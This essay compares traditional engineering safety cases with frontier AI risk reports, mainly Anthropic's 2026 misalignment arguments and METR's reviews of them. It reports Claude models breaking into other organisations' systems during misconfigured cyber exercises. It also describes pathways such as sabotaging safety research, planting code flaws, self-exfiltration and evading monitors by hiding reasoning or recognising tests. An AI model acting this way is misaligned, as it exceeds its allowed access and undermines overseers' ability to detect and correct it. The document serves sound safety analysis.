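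In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found that the evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. The three work at York University, a leading centre of safety case research, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The most relevant earlier study, a 2017 NASA report, relied on interviews and on literature that contained very little systematic testing. Reports of successful projects were hard to compare because the systems were so different. Companies also keep most safety cases private, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

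Because every safety activity costs money, Habli and colleagues prefer to ask whether a company gains more from writing a safety case than from spending the same effort on something else. They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, and few safety methods of any kind have passed that test. Prescriptive rules may also work better in some settings than in others.

One proposed study of aircraft software would compare a structured safety case, a detailed table of hazards, and the standard set of documents for certifying such software. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to find out whether each approach helped engineers understand how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation.

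Habli and colleagues hypothesized that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to the software for an ordinary airliner's wheel brakes, because engineers already understand that problem well. They thought it might prevent more incidents in an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the taxiway, but they have not tested either hypothesis. They expected the full study to be expensive and were unsure whether industry would pay for it, so they suggested that researchers start by observing how engineers on real projects write and use their safety cases.

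## First attempts at a complete case for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude models. By autumn 2026, their developers were publishing long arguments about safety, but none of these was a complete safety case. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no company's public claims adequately covered all the important questions about even one danger, that of people losing control of AI systems. Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. The closest to a complete case is a series of Anthropic reports, several of which METR has reviewed.

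### Templates, single dangers and wider reports

Government researchers have mostly written examples for others to follow. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute helped produce a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyber attacks, and in 2025 it helped sketch an argument that an AI research assistant is honest. Neither shows that an actual model is safe, because the template leaves developers to supply the evidence for their own model and the sketch depends on unfinished research.

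Anthropic started with a single danger in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against its intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models within a stated scope. METR agreed that the risk was low.

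Anthropic published two more reports on the same danger in early 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 based its argument on experience with earlier models, tests of the new one, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. Its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview added evidence about training and about skills that sabotage would require, such as keeping secrets.

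Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered several dangers together and began a series planned for every three to six months. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of research and development (R&D), and biological and chemical weapons. A model is misaligned, roughly, if its internal workings push it towards behaviour that a fully informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable.

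The August report is the broadest of these documents, but it covers only catastrophes and does not treat cyber attacks as a main danger in their own right. An offshore case, by contrast, had to include any explosion that could seriously injure one person.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies might begin to run outside their developers' control. The report is an outsider's study of one danger, so it is not a safety case either.

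### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The August report covers the period to 15 July 2026. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one, "Model 2", which Anthropic kept for internal use. The company lists eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code to help a later model, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions in a major government.

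Anthropic then divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means it appears in so many situations that tests should reveal it, or context-dependent, which means it appears only in conditions that tests might miss. For each type:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

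This has the same form as an offshore risk calculation, but Anthropic's claims mostly use words such as "unlikely" in place of numbers.

| Claim | What Anthropic concluded | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they were poor at complex reasoning without writing it down and at hiding their actions |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour that staff had seen looked like excessive zeal in completing a task |
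| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, the training process, and tests for misalignment |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar but weaker evidence, and the difficulty of completing any pathway |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need many attempts, and monitoring should catch at least one |
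| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Anthropic relies more on claim 3 |
| 7 | The list of pathways is sufficient | Staff could think of no other serious pathway |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to plant without detection, and few people have a motive |

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. If a model can hide its reasoning and actions, clean test results and an absence of monitoring alerts are little evidence that it is safe. The safety case for the Trawsfynydd reactor vessels had the same structure, with several apparently separate strands that all depended on the toughness of the steel.

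Claim 5 also assumes that each harmful attempt has an independent chance of detection. If so, monitoring that catches one attempt in five will catch at least one of 20 attempts 99 per cent of the time. But if every attempt is of a kind the monitor cannot recognise, it will catch none. Sizewell B's engineers faced this problem with four protection channels that ran the same program.

Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low", one step worse, because it had become less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as a downgrade of the company's own verdict from February.

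### METR's answer

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

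Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

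The reason for agreement matters as much as the agreement. An offshore engineer could argue that a pipe will not burst because the gas inside is at low pressure, without knowing how strong the pipe is. That argument may be sound, but it no longer holds when somebody raises the pressure. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited likewise no longer holds when the developer trains a more capable one, which Anthropic does every few months.

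After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could not have discovered this without those examples.

Anthropic withheld much more from a later METR study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing important evidence it could and could not discuss. Offshore safety cases were also confidential, but a regulator had full access to them and could reject them.

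In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The old gaps in a new industry

All five kinds of gap from the early offshore, nuclear and automotive cases have some counterpart in these reports.

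The hardest flaw to rule out in a safety case is a missing hazard. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the eight pathways cover deliberate harm but exclude sloppy work and honest mistakes. He points to OpenAI, whose models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In his view, most of the damage in the events around that attack was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. He adds that precautions against eight foreseen dangers are weak evidence of protection against a ninth. Offshore companies that started from an inventory of oil and gas equipment overlooked hazards in a similar way.

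Anthropic also didn't know that some of its tests were connected to the internet. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude was supposed to attack simulated targets offline, but a configuration mistake gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

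Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which staff found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. The fourth case was from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic published its February arguments about that model without knowing about the break-in.

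This weakens any argument that relies on "we would have noticed". Mowshowitz makes this point against claim 5, and he rejects claim 6 because unknown pervasive misalignment has, by definition, escaped detection so far. His objection is strongest for monitoring of tests, where these failures happened. Monitoring of ordinary work inside the company is a separate system and may work better.

Tests can also fail to show how a language model behaves in real use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. METR (2026) warned in its review of the Opus 4.6 report that it might have weakened the results. Offshore engineers could check their explosion models in a full-size rig, but making an AI test more realistic does not settle whether the model recognises it as a test.

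The February report contains the clearest gap in reasoning. Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and questions that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

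Finally, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, The Next Web reported. This failure resembles the blocked deluge nozzles on Piper Alpha more than a fault in a calculation, since even when a safety case requires a filter, someone has to check that it is on.

### How an AI model differs from an oil platform

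The comparison is limited because developers replace AI models much faster than oil companies replace offshore structures. The 216 offshore cases of 1993 described structures that would stand for decades, and HSE could take two years to accept them. METR's October review appeared 14 weeks after the last day that Anthropic's report covered. A regulator working at HSE's pace would still be reviewing a model long after its developer had replaced it.

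In a progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model at release. The company may also be a closer counterpart to an offshore platform than the model is. Its monitoring, security and working practices outlast any one model, so a safety case about them would need less rewriting, though it would still need new evidence about what each model can do.

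AI failures are also less well understood. Offshore engineers predicted explosion pressures badly, but they knew why gas burns and could measure the result. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a good score means that a model is aligned or that training has taught it to do well on that kind of test. Engineers testing reactor steel do not have this problem, because the steel is no tougher during a test than at other times.

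Frontier AI has only a few years of operating history, but those years have produced a large volume of records. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case as serious. No reactor protection system will ever produce so many records. However, the transcripts came from several models and many kinds of task, so they are weaker evidence about the next model than their number suggests. Claude may also miss the same things when it reviews transcripts as when it produces them.

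Even large numbers of tests can miss rare behaviour. The first search found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. At Sizewell B, 4,600 tests were enough to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. If the runs in the search were independent, a developer who tried 4,600 of them would have had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no break-in.

### Useful failure or false assurance

The best argument for attempting a full case is what the attempts have revealed. Anthropic found the fourth break-in because it was gathering evidence for an outside reviewer. It disclosed the contractor lapse in its own report and lowered its own rating. It also revised the Opus 4.6 report between February and March, while METR was reviewing it. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but now welcomes them, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming things it did not have to.

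Critics fear that an outside review makes a weak argument look sound. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a client.

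METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties have not made it uncritical. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. HSE could withhold acceptance until an owner fixed a drilling rig, whereas METR can only publish its disagreement, and in October Anthropic had the right to block even that. In this respect the reports resemble a car maker's safety case under ISO 26262 more than an offshore one.

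Cotra considers it premature to concentrate on verifying safety cases when companies' claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She would put more effort into producing evidence. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the data as they could, so that other scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. The argument at Trawsfynydd also lacked evidence, and writing it better would not have supplied the missing measurements.
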